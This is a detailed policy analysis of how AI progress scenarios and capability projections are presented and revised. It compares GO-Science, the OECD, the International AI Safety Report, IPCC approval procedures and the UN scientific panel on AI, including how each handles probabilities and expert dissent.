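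The interviews contain better information about likelihood. When asked what they expected in 2030, the experts described performance that matched the slowing and continuing scenarios. Some also thought a complete halt was plausible, and some thought superintelligence was. The executive summary reports the experts' agreement that no scenario could be ruled out, but omits which ones they expected.

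### How readers fill in missing probabilities

The main advantage of scenarios is that they present planners with extreme outcomes, such as a plateau or a take-off. A planner who sees only a projected time horizon of 230 hours in 2030 may never consider either.

Readers may assume that scenarios without probabilities are equally likely. With GO-Science's five scenarios, they would then infer a 40% chance that progress slows, 40% that it continues and 20% that it takes off, because GO-Science wrote two scenarios for each of the first two trajectories and one for the third. If it had split Take-Off into two, the implied chance of a take-off would have risen to 33% without any new evidence.

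GO-Science encourages readers to infer likelihood from the number of scenarios when it writes that commercial and security pressures drive rapid adoption "in most futures". It chose which futures to write, so "most" doesn't indicate how likely rapid adoption is.

The middle scenario can also become the default. "Progress continues" sounds neutral, although it is as much an assumption as the others. Officials under time pressure may plan for it alone. Using an even number of scenarios removes the exact middle, but officials can still be drawn to the one with a familiar label.

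GO-Science gives no probabilities for its scenarios, but it hints at them. It replaced "AI disappoints" partly because AI is "unlikely to conclusively disappoint". It also expects a few companies to keep dominating frontier AI, which makes Open Frontier, where many companies compete, less likely than not. Readers cannot check the rough probabilities these remarks imply, and those who miss the remarks are left to weight the scenarios equally.

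### The case for and against probabilities

Probabilities matter when preparation is expensive. Suppose that a measure costs C and would prevent a loss of L if a particular scenario happened. A planner who weighs expected costs should pay for it when

p > C / L

where p is the probability of the scenario. If the measure costs £10 million and would prevent a loss of £1 billion, it is worthwhile at any probability above 1%. An expert who puts the chance of a take-off at 5% and one who puts it at 30% would both pay for it. If it costs £150 million, the threshold is 15% and their disagreement decides the matter. Officials can therefore skip the argument about probability for cheap measures, but not for expensive ones.

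Forecasts with probabilities have also been better tested than scenarios. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* reports robust evidence that forecasting with human judgement and quantitative models is valuable, but little evidence that scenario exercises work. It treats this as a reason to be cautious about scenarios, not to give them up, since their users have shown little interest in evaluating them. GO-Science's scenarios would be hard to evaluate because GO-Science expects the future to combine elements of all five, so almost no outcome could show the set to be wrong.

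In a 2026 review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments plan for AI without first agreeing on probabilities, as defence planners do for a conflict over Taiwan. (Language models drafted most of the review, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it.) They suggest choosing futures that are plausible, consequential and poorly prepared for. Precise probabilities could tempt governments to prepare only for the most likely future, which is often also the most comfortable one.

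The probabilities would also be unstable. Sarma and colleagues describe a survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey conducted one year before. The date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. A percentage printed beside a scenario could be out of date before the next edition, and officials might keep quoting it.

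Assigning probabilities to scenarios is also technically difficult. Probabilities add up to 100% only if the outcomes are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility. GO-Science's scenarios overlap, and Hobbs and colleagues say that theirs do not cover every possibility. A detailed scenario is also very unlikely to come true in full. If it has six independent features, each with a 50% chance, the chance of all six occurring is only 1.6%. Giving the Take-Off scenario a probability of 1.6% would make it look negligible, even if AI had a much larger chance of outperforming experts by 2030.

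This objection applies to probabilities for whole stories, but not to probabilities for the events inside them. An official could divide the possible software horizons of mid-2030 into three bands that cover every possibility without overlapping: under 48 hours, 48 to 580 hours, and over 580 hours. Experts could then give a probability for each band, and the report could print their individual answers if they disagreed. The stories would describe what life in each band might be like.

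Sarma and colleagues also suggest making forecasts conditional by asking how they would change under different policies. A minister who hears only that an event has a 20% chance learns little about whether a particular policy would raise or lower it. Conditional forecasts fit well with GO-Science's decision to leave UK policy out of its scenarios. The department could ask forecasters for the chance of severe job losses with and without a proposed policy.

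*Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, a method from RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus, combines scenario planning with crowdsourced forecasts. It adapts GO-Science's technique of identifying factors that are both important and uncertain, because forecasts of those factors are the most valuable. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) also presents forecasting as an addition to scenario planning rather than a replacement. Governments that distrust all the probabilities can still use capability-based planning, which means building general abilities that would help in many futures.

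For a published AI report, the best compromise is probably to give probabilities for the rate of progress but not for full scenarios. If experts refuse to give numbers, the report should at least say which scenarios they expect, both in the main text, as Hobbs and colleagues do, and in the summary.

### How the scenarios had aged by late 2026

The oldest scenarios are the most out of date. In "AI disappoints", only a few organisations would use even semi-autonomous agents by 2030, and most people would feel indifferent towards AI. By October 2025, ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, and by 2026 GO-Science was describing increasingly autonomous agents that could complete long tasks. In the "knife edge" scenario, open-source developers lagged far behind the leading companies' capabilities. In 2026, GO-Science estimated that open models matched closed ones after about three months.

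The OECD's stalling scenario was already out of date when the OECD published it in February 2026. It caps the software horizon at four hours, but METR's figure had reached 12 hours that month. By November, it had reached 27 hours on METR's newer tasks.

Even the accelerating scenario projected slower progress than was later measured. Starting from 137 minutes in October 2025, with the first doubling taking seven months and the next taking 10% less time, the horizon would have reached about nine hours by November 2026. Starting from METR's later, higher estimate for GPT-5 gives about 14 hours. The measured horizon was nearly twice the 14-hour figure. The comparison is inexact because the tasks changed, and it does not show that AI was ahead of the scenario in robotics or social skills.

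One of the paper's arguments against acceleration has also weakened. Hobbs and colleagues cited a trial in which AI tools slowed experienced developers by about 20%, although other trials found gains. METR later estimated that AI had helped to double Anthropic's pace of progress, which is evidence for acceleration.

These results undermine the level at which the OECD expected progress to stall, but progress could still stall at a different level. Hobbs and colleagues themselves mention a future in which AI advances rapidly until 2027 and then plateaus. A revised stalling scenario could keep the same causes and start from a horizon of 27 hours.

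GO-Science's 2026 scenarios are newer, but their lowest trajectory, Slow Burn, is already nearly out of date for software. In that scenario, AI can complete tasks that take people days by 2030, and 27 hours is more than three working days. But Slow Burn also assumes better reliability than in 2026, so a 50% success rate does not fully match it.

In the middle trajectory, AI completes tasks that take a month or longer. If the 50% horizon doubles every seven months from 12 hours, it would reach a working month of 167 hours in May 2028. The 80% horizon, which was about 70 minutes in February 2026, would reach that length in April 2030. "Continued" progress therefore fits this older trend only if GO-Science means the 80% success rate. At the recent pace of 3.6 months per doubling, even the 80% horizon would reach a working month in spring 2028.

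None of the three sets of scenarios has a revision date. GO-Science tells departments to work out what they would need to measure to know which future they are heading towards, but does not list any indicators. Hobbs and colleagues give the cut-off date for their evidence, so readers can at least judge its age. Annual updates might not be frequent enough, because horizons would grow tenfold in a year if they doubled every 3.6 months.

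Sarma and colleagues instead recommend revising scenarios when specific events occur. They suggest reconsidering any slow-progress scenario if AI completes multiweek software projects on its own or substantially automates more than half of AI research. As worded, the first trigger could be disputed. GO-Science reported "early signs" of weeks-long tasks in June 2026, while METR's 50% horizon was still under four working days in November.

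## Deciding whose disagreement is recorded

Officials can use scenarios to plan while experts disagree, but readers of a report also need to know what the disagreement is about, so someone has to choose which objections to print. For the International AI Safety Report, the Chair makes the final decision. Governments and scientists negotiate every line of the IPCC's summaries, and the United Nations has left the choice to the 40 experts on its new AI panel.

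### The powers of the Chair and the panel

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short document of principles and procedures, sets the rules for the International AI Safety Report. The Chair, Yoshua Bengio, makes the final decision on the scope, the choice of writers and the content, including the wording. A panel of nominees from some 30 countries and a few international bodies advises him but has no vote. It is supposed to meet at least twice while each report is in preparation, with the Chair presiding. A secretariat hosted by the UK government at AISI collects the panel's comments and coordinates the edits.

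The writers have to acknowledge "where and why" experts in the wider field disagree, and to describe the debate objectively. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) stated that some experts thought a slowdown by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress possible or likely. It attributed many disagreements about risk to different expectations of how fast AI will improve and how well society will respond. Readers learn where experts disagree and partly why, but not how many hold each view.

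Panel members also have the right to record their disagreement. The Chair and the secretariat first seek consensus among the panel, and if they fail, the Chair decides. Members then receive a near-final draft, and any who still disagree can have a note printed in a footnote or an appendix. Writers, senior advisers and outside reviewers do not have this right, although the writers are named on the report.

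These procedures formally covered only the first two publications, the interim report and the January 2025 edition. The UK government was supposed to review the procedures before any later publication. On a web page updated in July 2025, it still said that the report could note dissenting views. That option probably remained open for the 2026 edition, although that edition's account of its process does not mention it.

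### How a draft moved through review in 2026

According to Bengio and colleagues, a team of more than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition, and outside specialists commented on the early drafts. The team then sent a consolidated draft to the panel, a group of senior advisers, and reviewers from industry and civil society. The acknowledgements list 18 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and 30 civil society organisations. The writers and the Chair considered the comments and incorporated them "where appropriate".

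Bengio excluded companies from the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest, but they joined the reviewers for the January 2025 edition.

Suppose an AI company employee, a senior adviser and Brazil's nominee to the panel all objected to the projection that AI systems could complete tasks of several days by 2030. All three could send comments, and the writers could add a caveat, describe the opposing view or leave the sentence unchanged. If the writers left it unchanged, the nominee could ask for a printed note of the objection, provided the 2024 rule still applied. The other two could not ask for one, even if they knew more about the subject.

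### Two notes from one panel member

The interim report's "Differing views" section contains two notes, both from Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, Ireland's nominee. The other 31 panel members left none.

In the first note, Seoighe called the report's general tone "excessively negative". Seoighe accepted that the writers had described the future as open, but worried that their language could make the outlook seem bleak whatever people did, which might weaken the report's influence on policymakers. The second note contained requests for later editions to assess how generative AI affects education, democratic processes and the information ecosystem, and to cover regulation as well as technical solutions. It also listed the lack of attention to human rights assessments as a significant omission.

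Both notes are about emphasis and coverage, and neither disputes a projection, a probability or a piece of evidence. The duty to describe scientific debates would not have brought out these disagreements. The notes appear on page 86, after the conclusion and the Chair's closing remarks, so anyone quoting from the executive summary would probably miss them.

The contents pages of the 2025 and 2026 editions list no section for differing views. Dissent may still appear in footnotes, which the rules also allow, but neither edition gathers objections in one place as the interim report did. Seoighe was still on the panel for the 2025 edition. Bengio (2025) wrote near the start of *International AI Safety Report* that AI helps people and organisations most of the time, possibly in answer to the complaint about tone. By contrast, the 2026 edition narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier of AI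 capabilities and left human rights to other assessments, including the UN's.

Panel members may have disagreed even if a report prints no dissent. The writers may have changed the text to satisfy objectors, or members may have thought a public note too awkward for their government or their objection too minor to publish. Members may also be reluctant to add notes because the UK government expects them to promote the findings in their own countries. Contributors to both the interim and 2025 editions stated that they continued to disagree on questions "minor and major", so disagreement remained after drafting even when no one signed a note.

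A panel can also look more united after losing a member, because a country that withdraws has no nominee to write a dissent. The United States had a nominee on the panel for the first two publications, an official from the Department of Commerce. Of the 30 countries listed in the 2025 edition, it is the only one missing from the 2026 list.

The Chair could make the record much easier to read by adding one sentence stating how many members received the near-final draft and how many asked for a note. Readers would learn far more from "None of the 32 members asked for a note" than from the absence of an appendix.

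### How governments approve an IPCC summary

Scientists write the IPCC's full reports, which run to thousands of pages, and governments review them. Governments have much more control over the short summary for policymakers. The IPCC (2024) calls the procedure for the summary "approval" and describes it as a dialogue between the governments that will use the report and the scientists who wrote it.

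De Pryck, in *Governmental Approval*, explains how governments approve IPCC reports, drawing partly on observation of plenary sessions between 2014 and 2022. Governments first approve an outline of the report. Their comments on a later draft show the authors which disputes are likely. They then send delegates to a session that usually lasts a week. The delegates go through the summary line by line while the authors sit on a podium and respond to requests for changes.

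If a few delegations object to a sentence, they may meet the authors informally at the back of the room. If many object, the session's chair can set up a contact group, co-led by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country. The sentence then returns to the full session and stands if nobody asks to speak against it.

When the two sides cannot find wording that the authors accept, the IPCC can record the disagreement in a footnote. But delegates rarely want their country named in the summary, and usually ask for their reservations to go into the minutes instead. They can also agree to delete the sentence, which leaves no sign of the disagreement in the published summary.

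The authors have some power, because changing a statement without their consent would expose the IPCC to severe criticism. De Pryck recounts that delegates nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice from a summary of the fifth assessment, completed in 2014. The authors threatened to resign, and the two sides reached agreement the next day.

### What approval does to the text

Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016), in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, compared drafts of the summaries with the approved versions. According to Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*, the sample was eight summaries from the 2007 and 2014 assessments.

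Government review and approval generally made the summaries longer, by 17 to 53%, but politically sensitive passages on which governments could not agree became shorter. In the one summary that the researchers followed through every stage, most of the changes came before the approval session, when the authors were mainly improving clarity, rigour and explanation. Changes during the session had more to do with policy relevance, more complete lists of examples and nuances of expert judgement. Only some of the summaries became easier to read during review and approval.

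These results are evidence against the idea that governments simply cut material from reports. But a word count doesn't distinguish useful detail from vague qualifications, and the study did not count how many caveats disappeared. Two of its four authors had a stake in the subject. Christopher Field had co-chaired an IPCC working group and called the approval process "a little jewel", and Michael Mastrandrea had led the IPCC's guidance on uncertainty.

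Individual cases give a less favourable picture:

- In 2013, China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed references to a "carbon budget", the total amount of carbon dioxide that people can emit before warming passes a given level. *Changing climate change* reports that this was the last part of the summary to win approval. The authors had heard about the opposition in advance and had made sure that they could back up every sentence.
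- In 2014, governments fought over a graph of emissions by countries' income level and a paragraph on how well the Kyoto Protocol had worked. Both bore on the negotiations that led to the Paris Agreement. Frustrated authors complained that the result was a summary *by* policymakers instead of one for them.
- During approval of the sixth assessment's final summary, Finland tried to add that fossil fuels are the root cause of climate change. Saudi Arabia objected and the line stayed out, according to a journalist whom EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* quotes.

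People write about the sentences that caused disputes, so these cases cannot show how often approval weakens a summary. Governments objected most to findings that affected what particular countries would have to do, so those findings are at risk of being weakened.

Government pressure can also add caveats. De Pryck cites research reporting that, in the IPCC's early years, Saudi Arabia and the United States repeatedly tried to focus debate on the remaining uncertainties in order to delay action. A summary with many caveats may therefore not represent its evidence any more fairly than one with few. Anyone checking an approved summary should ask whether each caveat appears in the underlying chapter and comes with a reason.

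Authors may also soften a draft before any government sees it, and comparing drafts would not reveal this. De Pryck notes that they sometimes censor themselves when they expect a passage to cross a government's "red line".

### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 and appointed its 40 members on 12 February 2026. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that the United States asked for a recorded vote and objected to the panel's mandate. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel* (2026) gives the result as 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

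Governments chose the members of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI but do not approve what they write. The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (July 2026) states that the panel had full discretion over the content and that members serve in a personal capacity. The panel's mandate is to document scientific consensus and disagreements, without prescribing policy.

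The founding resolution does not specify how the panel should do this. Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, writes that governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text, which left the panel to write its own rules. Developing countries had wanted a limited channel for governments to give the panel guidance, but richer countries opposed any. Oweke had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, so this insider's account is not neutral.

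The panel describes its preliminary report as a "broad consensus" and adds that it does not expect any member to endorse every point. Readers cannot tell which points lacked support, or how much. The executive summary mentions no disagreement among experts. It gives a doubling time of four to seven months for the length of software tasks and projects tasks of days or weeks "if this rate of improvement continues", but does not mention that some experts doubt the trend will last. It also warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods of managing the risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The 2024 interim report said that experts had no consensus on how likely such outcomes were.

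Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, criticise the panel for smoothing over disagreement that its mandate requires it to document. They want the panel to publish a threshold for consensus and a rule for minority positions, and to use calibrated language for uncertainty. The criticism is fair, although the panel had first met only four months before publication. It can still adopt such rules before its first comprehensive report, which the United Nations expects in 2027.

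### Proposals for votes and dissent notes

In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, a paper from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, the political scientists Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) proposed a design that gave governments more influence than the one the UN later chose. Independent experts would write an annual report that included "all credible positions" on each issue, and a council of 40 member states would review it. Any state could add a footnote of dissent, but changing the experts' wording would take a two-thirds vote. Separate councils for industry and civil society could add footnotes if their members were unanimous.

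With all 40 states voting, an amendment would need 27 votes, so a single government could not hold up a sentence, although it can at the IPCC. A government that lost the vote could still record its objection. But the council would also have to approve the whole report, by a two-thirds vote if it could not reach consensus. Any 14 states could then block a report that they had failed to amend. And 27 states could remove a caveat that the experts wanted to keep, since the proposal gives the experts no veto.

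Dissent footnotes are so easy to add that a government could cast doubt on a well-supported finding simply by objecting to it. Requiring each note to identify the disputed claim and give evidence would help readers tell a scientific objection from a political one.

| Process | Who settles the wording | Who can have dissent recorded |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | The Chair | Panel members, in a footnote or appendix |
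| IPCC summary for policymakers | Governments, by consensus and in dialogue with the authors | Governments, in a footnote or the minutes |
| UN scientific panel | Its 40 members | No rule in the preliminary report |
| Oxford proposal | The experts, unless two-thirds of a council of 40 states vote for a change | Any state on the council, in a footnote |

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (2024) grew out of a workshop that the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, held with the Oxford initiative. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues argued that no single process could be fast, rigorous and politically legitimate at once, and recommended two. The UN would produce a broad report on AI every several years, closely involving its member states as the IPCC does. Independent scientists would publish a separate annual report on the risks of advanced AI.

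They advised against a purely scientist-led process at the UN because they thought it could dilute the content on AI risks without gaining the legitimacy that comes from involving governments. The UN has since built something close to that process. There are now two reports, as they recommended, but scientists control both and don't need governments to approve them.

The two groups also overlap. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and at least four more members of the UN panel have been writers, advisers or country nominees for the International AI Safety Report. Pouget and colleagues favoured sharing some experts to help the two processes coordinate, but the overlap makes agreement between the reports weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups would be.

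### Independence against ownership

The case for government approval is that officials find it hard to dismiss a text their own delegates accepted. Approval also gives governments a sense of ownership of the text. De Pryck adds that their comments often make abstract statements clearer and more practical. Campaigners have used approved summaries as evidence in court.

That ownership is limited, because approval makes a summary harder to disown but does not commit a government to act on it. After approving the summary of the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, the United States stated in the minutes that its approval was not an endorsement of all the findings. Later that year it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a proposal for the UN climate conference to "welcome" the report.

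For AI projections, the drawback of requiring approval would depend on the kind of statement. A range calculated from published data is fairly easy to defend in a negotiation because anyone can check it. But a delegation could raise or lower the stated probability that a trend will continue without making an obvious error. Pouget and colleagues think the danger of political dilution is greatest when authors have to assign likelihoods to future scenarios. They note that critics have accused the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of compromise.

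Governments could approve a short annual summary without adopting the IPCC's timetable. Pouget and colleagues put the IPCC's whole process at five to seven years, and an AI projection would be useless long before then. But most of that time goes into planning, writing and review, and the approval session takes only a week or two. With an annual summary, governments would have less time to resolve their disputes and might delete more.

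Independent authors can keep an awkward caveat, but nothing forces them to, as the UN panel's executive summary shows. For reports that mainly project technical trends, independent authorship still seems better, because the most useful sentences are also the ones governments could most easily distort. Governments that want more influence could comment on drafts and sign dissent notes, which would leave the authors' wording intact.

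### Whether the Chair's views shape the result

A Chair who picks the writers, sets the scope and settles disputes could steer a report without editing its text. This concern is natural given Bengio's public warnings about advanced AI. Pouget and colleagues listed the Chair's "full editorial control" among the interim report's limitations, and also noted that the UK alone had set the procedures. One of those colleagues, Kwan Yee Ng, had helped write the interim report.

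Tucker and colleagues make a related criticism of the UN panel, writing that its emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk mirrors the research agendas of some of its most prominent members. They name no one, but presumably Bengio is one of them. Without questioning anyone's integrity, they object that the panel never explained how it chose and ranked its topics, so readers cannot tell whether the emphasis came from the evidence or from who was on the panel.

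The standard defence of the Chair's choices is the disclaimer in every edition of the International AI Safety Report that the text does not necessarily represent the Chair's views. This defence is weak because it does not address how the Chair used the power to select. A better defence is that governments commissioned the report after a summit on frontier AI, so a focus on frontier risks was part of the job. The UN panel cannot use this defence, because its mandate covers opportunities and impacts as well as risks.

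Bengio also included people who disagree. Arvind Narayanan, the critic of AI hype who had reviewed the UK's 2023 discussion paper, was a senior adviser on all three editions, and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor was a writer on the last two. Their presence makes a one-sided report less likely, but readers cannot tell from a list of names whose comments Bengio accepted.

Bengio has sometimes kept his personal judgement separate from the shared text. Writing for the 2025 edition ended on 5 December 2024, and OpenAI then announced much stronger test results for its o3 model. Bengio discussed them in a signed Chair's note, where he wrote that progress might stay fast or even accelerate and admitted he had thought one of the results was out of reach. The signature showed readers whose opinion it was, and the note came before the key findings, a far more prominent position than Seoighe's objections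 had in the interim report.

The dispute over the Chair's influence is hard to settle because outsiders would need to see what reviewers asked for and what the Chair refused. Mach and colleagues could study the IPCC's summaries because they had successive drafts to compare. Under the UK government's principles, the process should be open, but the secretariat does not have to publish drafts, comments or replies. Tucker and colleagues want the UN to publish expert feedback with a short response to each comment. Doing the same with the panel's comments would let readers judge the Chair's influence for themselves.

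## Revising projections between editions: the International AI Safety Report and the UK trends report

Outsiders can compare the published editions of the International AI Safety Report but cannot read its drafts. Three editions discuss future capabilities at length: the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* of May 2024 and the full editions of January 2025 and February 2026. Two shorter Key Updates came out between the full editions. The table includes only the first, because the second covers safeguards and risk management.

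| Edition | Compute projection | Benchmark or task-length projection | Range | Condition | Stated disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 40 to 100 times the largest published models by the end of 2026 | None | 40–100 for compute, 3–20 for efficiency | Recent trends continue | Whether scaling is enough or AI needs conceptual breakthroughs |
| January 2025 | 100 times the largest models of 2023 by the end of 2026, and 10,000 times by 2030 | None | None for compute | Recent trends continue, which depends on investment and policy | Whether scaling can overcome the limitations of current systems |
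| October 2025 (First Key Update) | None | None, only new measurements | None | None | Whether higher scores reflect genuine reasoning |
| February 2026 | 125 times or about 3,000 times current levels by 2030 | Software tasks of several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030; a FrontierMath forecast | 2–6 for yearly efficiency, none for task length | Trends continue | "Little expert consensus" on the most likely trajectory |

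The first two editions of the International AI Safety Report projected only the resources that go into AI. The 2024 edition stated that there was no agreed method for predicting how fast AI would advance. METR published its time-horizon trend in March 2025, and the 2026 edition used it to project what AI systems will be able to do.

The account of expert disagreement also changed. According to the interim report, some researchers thought that much more compute and moderate innovation could produce human-level systems, while others thought that current systems lacked causal reasoning, common sense and flexible models of the world, which more compute would not supply. Bengio kept this debate in the January 2025 edition. By 2026, Bengio and colleagues had shifted the emphasis to shortages of data and energy, returns on investment, and whether AI will speed up AI research. Officials can monitor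 most of these more easily than common sense in AI systems. But the phrase "little expert consensus" doesn't show how many experts expect each outcome, and the chapter reprints the OECD's four scenarios without reporting which ones the OECD's interviewees expected.

### One efficiency estimate in three forms

The interim report and both full editions begin the chapter with a box of key information, and each box has a different figure for algorithmic efficiency. The interim report gives an improvement of 1.5 to 3 times a year, the January 2025 edition gives 3 times, with the note "higher uncertainty", and the 2026 edition gives 2 to 6 times. Anyone who compared only the boxes might conclude that algorithms had started improving twice as fast.

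The central estimate hardly changed. The first two texts report that the compute needed for a given performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months, an improvement of 2.8 times a year. Near the end of the 2026 chapter, Bengio and colleagues write that studies suggest an improvement of 3 times a year but cannot rule out rates from 2 to 6 times a year. This is more informative than the box because it separates the best estimate from the range of possible values.

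The change in January 2025 also raised the projection. The interim report projected that techniques would be 3 to 20 times more efficient by the end of 2026, while the January edition gave 27 times, above the entire earlier range. Part of the difference comes from the starting date, since 27 is three years of threefold growth and the interim projection covered about two years and eight months. The rest comes from dropping the lower growth rates. Neither the box nor the passage on efficiency states that the earlier estimate was lower.

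### Compute and electricity to 2030

The 2026 edition contains two projections of compute growth by 2030 that differ by a factor of about 25. According to the box, the compute used for the largest models could grow 125-fold without hitting hard limits. According to the main text, it would grow roughly 3,000-fold at a rate of five times a year. The first figure equals three years of growth at that rate, and the second equals five.

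The chapter's technical supplement provides a check on both projections. It projects that training runs in 2030 will use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and describes 100,000 times as possible given trends in chip production. If compute grew fivefold a year from early 2023 to early 2026, the largest models already used about 125 times as much as GPT-4. Another 125-fold increase would bring the total to about 16,000 times, close to the supplement's projection. A 3,000-fold increase would bring it to 375,000 times, well beyond the 100,000 that the supplement describes as possible. The larger projection stays within that limit only if the largest models of early 2026 used less than about 33 times GPT-4's compute. The 125-fold figure may be an estimate of what is feasible and the 3,000-fold figure a plain extension of the trend, but the chapter does not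 explain the difference.

In January 2025, the International AI Safety Report projected that the largest training runs of 2030 would need 1 to 5 gigawatts of electricity. The 2026 edition raised the projection to 4 to 16 gigawatts. Both editions conclude that energy will probably not stop compute from growing at current rates before the end of the decade. However, the 2026 edition bases that conclusion on American infrastructure that could support runs "on the scale of 10 GW", which is below the upper part of the new range. The chapter's "Updates" passage does not mention the revision.

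The caveat about continued scaling is weaker in the 2026 edition. The January 2025 edition said that the pace of scaling would more likely than not become infeasible after the 2020s. The box in the 2026 edition says that "some experts expect" the necessary data, chips, money and energy to become harder to obtain, and that researchers may find ways around the shortages. The new wording may be a fair response to new evidence, but people who read only the 2026 edition would not know that the earlier judgement was firmer.

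The interim report's projection for the end of 2026 is the first whose date has arrived, but outsiders still cannot reliably tell whether it was correct. The largest model with a publicly reported compute budget in 2023 was Inflection-2, at 10<sup>25</sup> operations. From that baseline, the projection implies models trained with 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> operations. But the interim report warns that estimates for recent undisclosed models may be wrong by a factor of five. A model estimated at 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations could therefore have used anything from 10<sup>26</sup>, below the projected range, to 2.5 × 10<sup>27</sup>, above it. Kaplan's disclosure that most Claude models of 2026 used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations does not settle the question, because the projection was about "some" models and a single very large one would make it true.

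### Results that arrived after the deadline

Bengio added a Chair's note on OpenAI's o3 after the January 2025 edition was written. The note charts scores on four difficult tests: FrontierMath, ARC-AGI (abstract reasoning), SWE-bench (software repairs), and a mathematics competition for elite students. On some tests, o3 outperformed many, but not all, human experts.

Bengio cautioned that these results came from the developer, that the model was not yet available, and that nobody outside the company had information about how well it did open-ended work. The chart plots o3 at its announcement date and other models at their release dates, as disclosed in the caption. This makes recent progress look slightly faster than it would if the chart used the same type of date for every model. In the note, Bengio also asks readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the writers assessed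 the risks.

The note changed no figures in the chapter. The chapter's projections were about training compute, whereas the o3 results were evidence for the value of giving a model more compute while it works on a problem. Using OpenAI's earlier o1 model as an example, the chapter had already described that approach as a possible alternative if ordinary scaling stopped producing gains. The new results were relevant to the chapter's opening statement that capabilities could advance "slowly, rapidly, or extremely rapidly". They made slow progress less likely, at least on tests of reasoning, though the note doesn't state this directly. A footnote in the chapter sends readers to the note, which is helpful because many officials will open only the chapter they need.

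Later in 2025, the team began publishing Key Updates so that it would not have to rely on last-minute notes. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl argued that a single yearly report could not keep up. In October 2025, the International AI Safety Report's First Key Update reported that the best 50% time horizon had risen from 18 minutes to over two hours in a year. It also reported that the best models' scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from over 100 subjects, had risen from under 5% in early 2024 to about 26%.

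The update contains strong caveats about these gains. In one study, reasoning models' scores fell by up to 65% when researchers rephrased the questions. In another, models reproduced up to 35% of the text of SWE-bench Verified problems word for word, compared with 18% for similar tasks from other benchmarks, which suggests they had memorised some of the problems during training. The update also mentions preliminary evidence of similar exponential trends in computer use and self-driving, but warns that it is less robust.

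Growth from 18 minutes to two hours in a year means a doubling time of about 4.4 months. The 2026 edition, published four months later, nevertheless used a doubling time of seven months. That figure describes the trend since 2019, so both can be correct, and it fits the edition's own figures for 80% success fairly well, which rose from under 10 minutes to about half an hour in a year. But starting from 30 minutes in December 2025, the 80% horizon would reach eight hours in April 2028 at the slower pace and ten months earlier, in June 2027, at the faster one. Giving the second date as well would have shown readers how a recent acceleration would affect the projection.

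### The task-length projection of 2026

Bengio and colleagues give slightly different figures for the time horizon. The 80% horizon is 30 minutes in the main text, 25 minutes in the chapter on current capabilities, and "around 20–30 minutes" in the technical supplement. The 50% horizon is either "just over two hours" or 2.5 hours. These differences are small, since at a doubling every seven months, lowering the baseline from 30 minutes to 20 delays every later date by four months. A single, dated baseline would still make the projection easier to check.

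The supplement adds that models with a 50% horizon of 2.5 hours succeed less than 25% of the time on four-hour tasks. If all the figures came from one of METR's success curves, the success rate at four hours would be about 41%, given 80% at 25 minutes and 50% at 2.5 hours. The lower figure may come from raw results on a small group of long tasks. It is a useful warning about how quickly performance can drop, but readers cannot combine it with the 80% and 50% horizons.

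The chapter charts the 80% horizon over time, but the caption doesn't mention error bars, so readers couldn't tell what kind of uncertainty any bars on the chart covered. The text gives no interval for either the horizon or the doubling time. An interval for the doubling time was easy to obtain, because the chapter cites Kwa and colleagues, who give one of 166 to 240 days. If that interval is applied to the 80% horizon, the horizon would reach eight hours between October 2027 and August 2028.

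The verbal caveats about the 80% success rate and the missing "messy" features of real work are much better. Two further caveats are that a success rate high enough for professional use may require innovations, and that projections for other fields are scarce. An error bar could not have conveyed any of this. However, the most important caveats appear after the passage that introduces the trend. That passage includes only the restriction to "well-specified" tasks, the 80% success rate and the condition that the trend continues.

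The chapter briefly assesses the previous edition, concluding that developments had "largely remained consistent with the rapid AI progress trajectories" set out in January 2025. This is fair but a weak test, because the earlier edition had treated slow, rapid and extremely rapid progress as possible without giving probabilities. Almost any result would have matched one of them.

### Probabilities from the Forecasting Research Institute

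The International AI Safety Report's chapters on future capabilities contained no numerical probabilities until 2026. The probabilities added that year come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters. Bengio explains in the foreword that the team used the institute's work and the OECD's to help policymakers understand the range of possible outcomes.

The most important figures come from a pilot study and give the probability of a threefold acceleration, in which progress equal to that of 2018 to 2024 would take two years. The median estimate was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters. Printing both shows policymakers that the answer depends on whom they ask. The chapter does not report how many people took part or how much individuals within each group disagreed.

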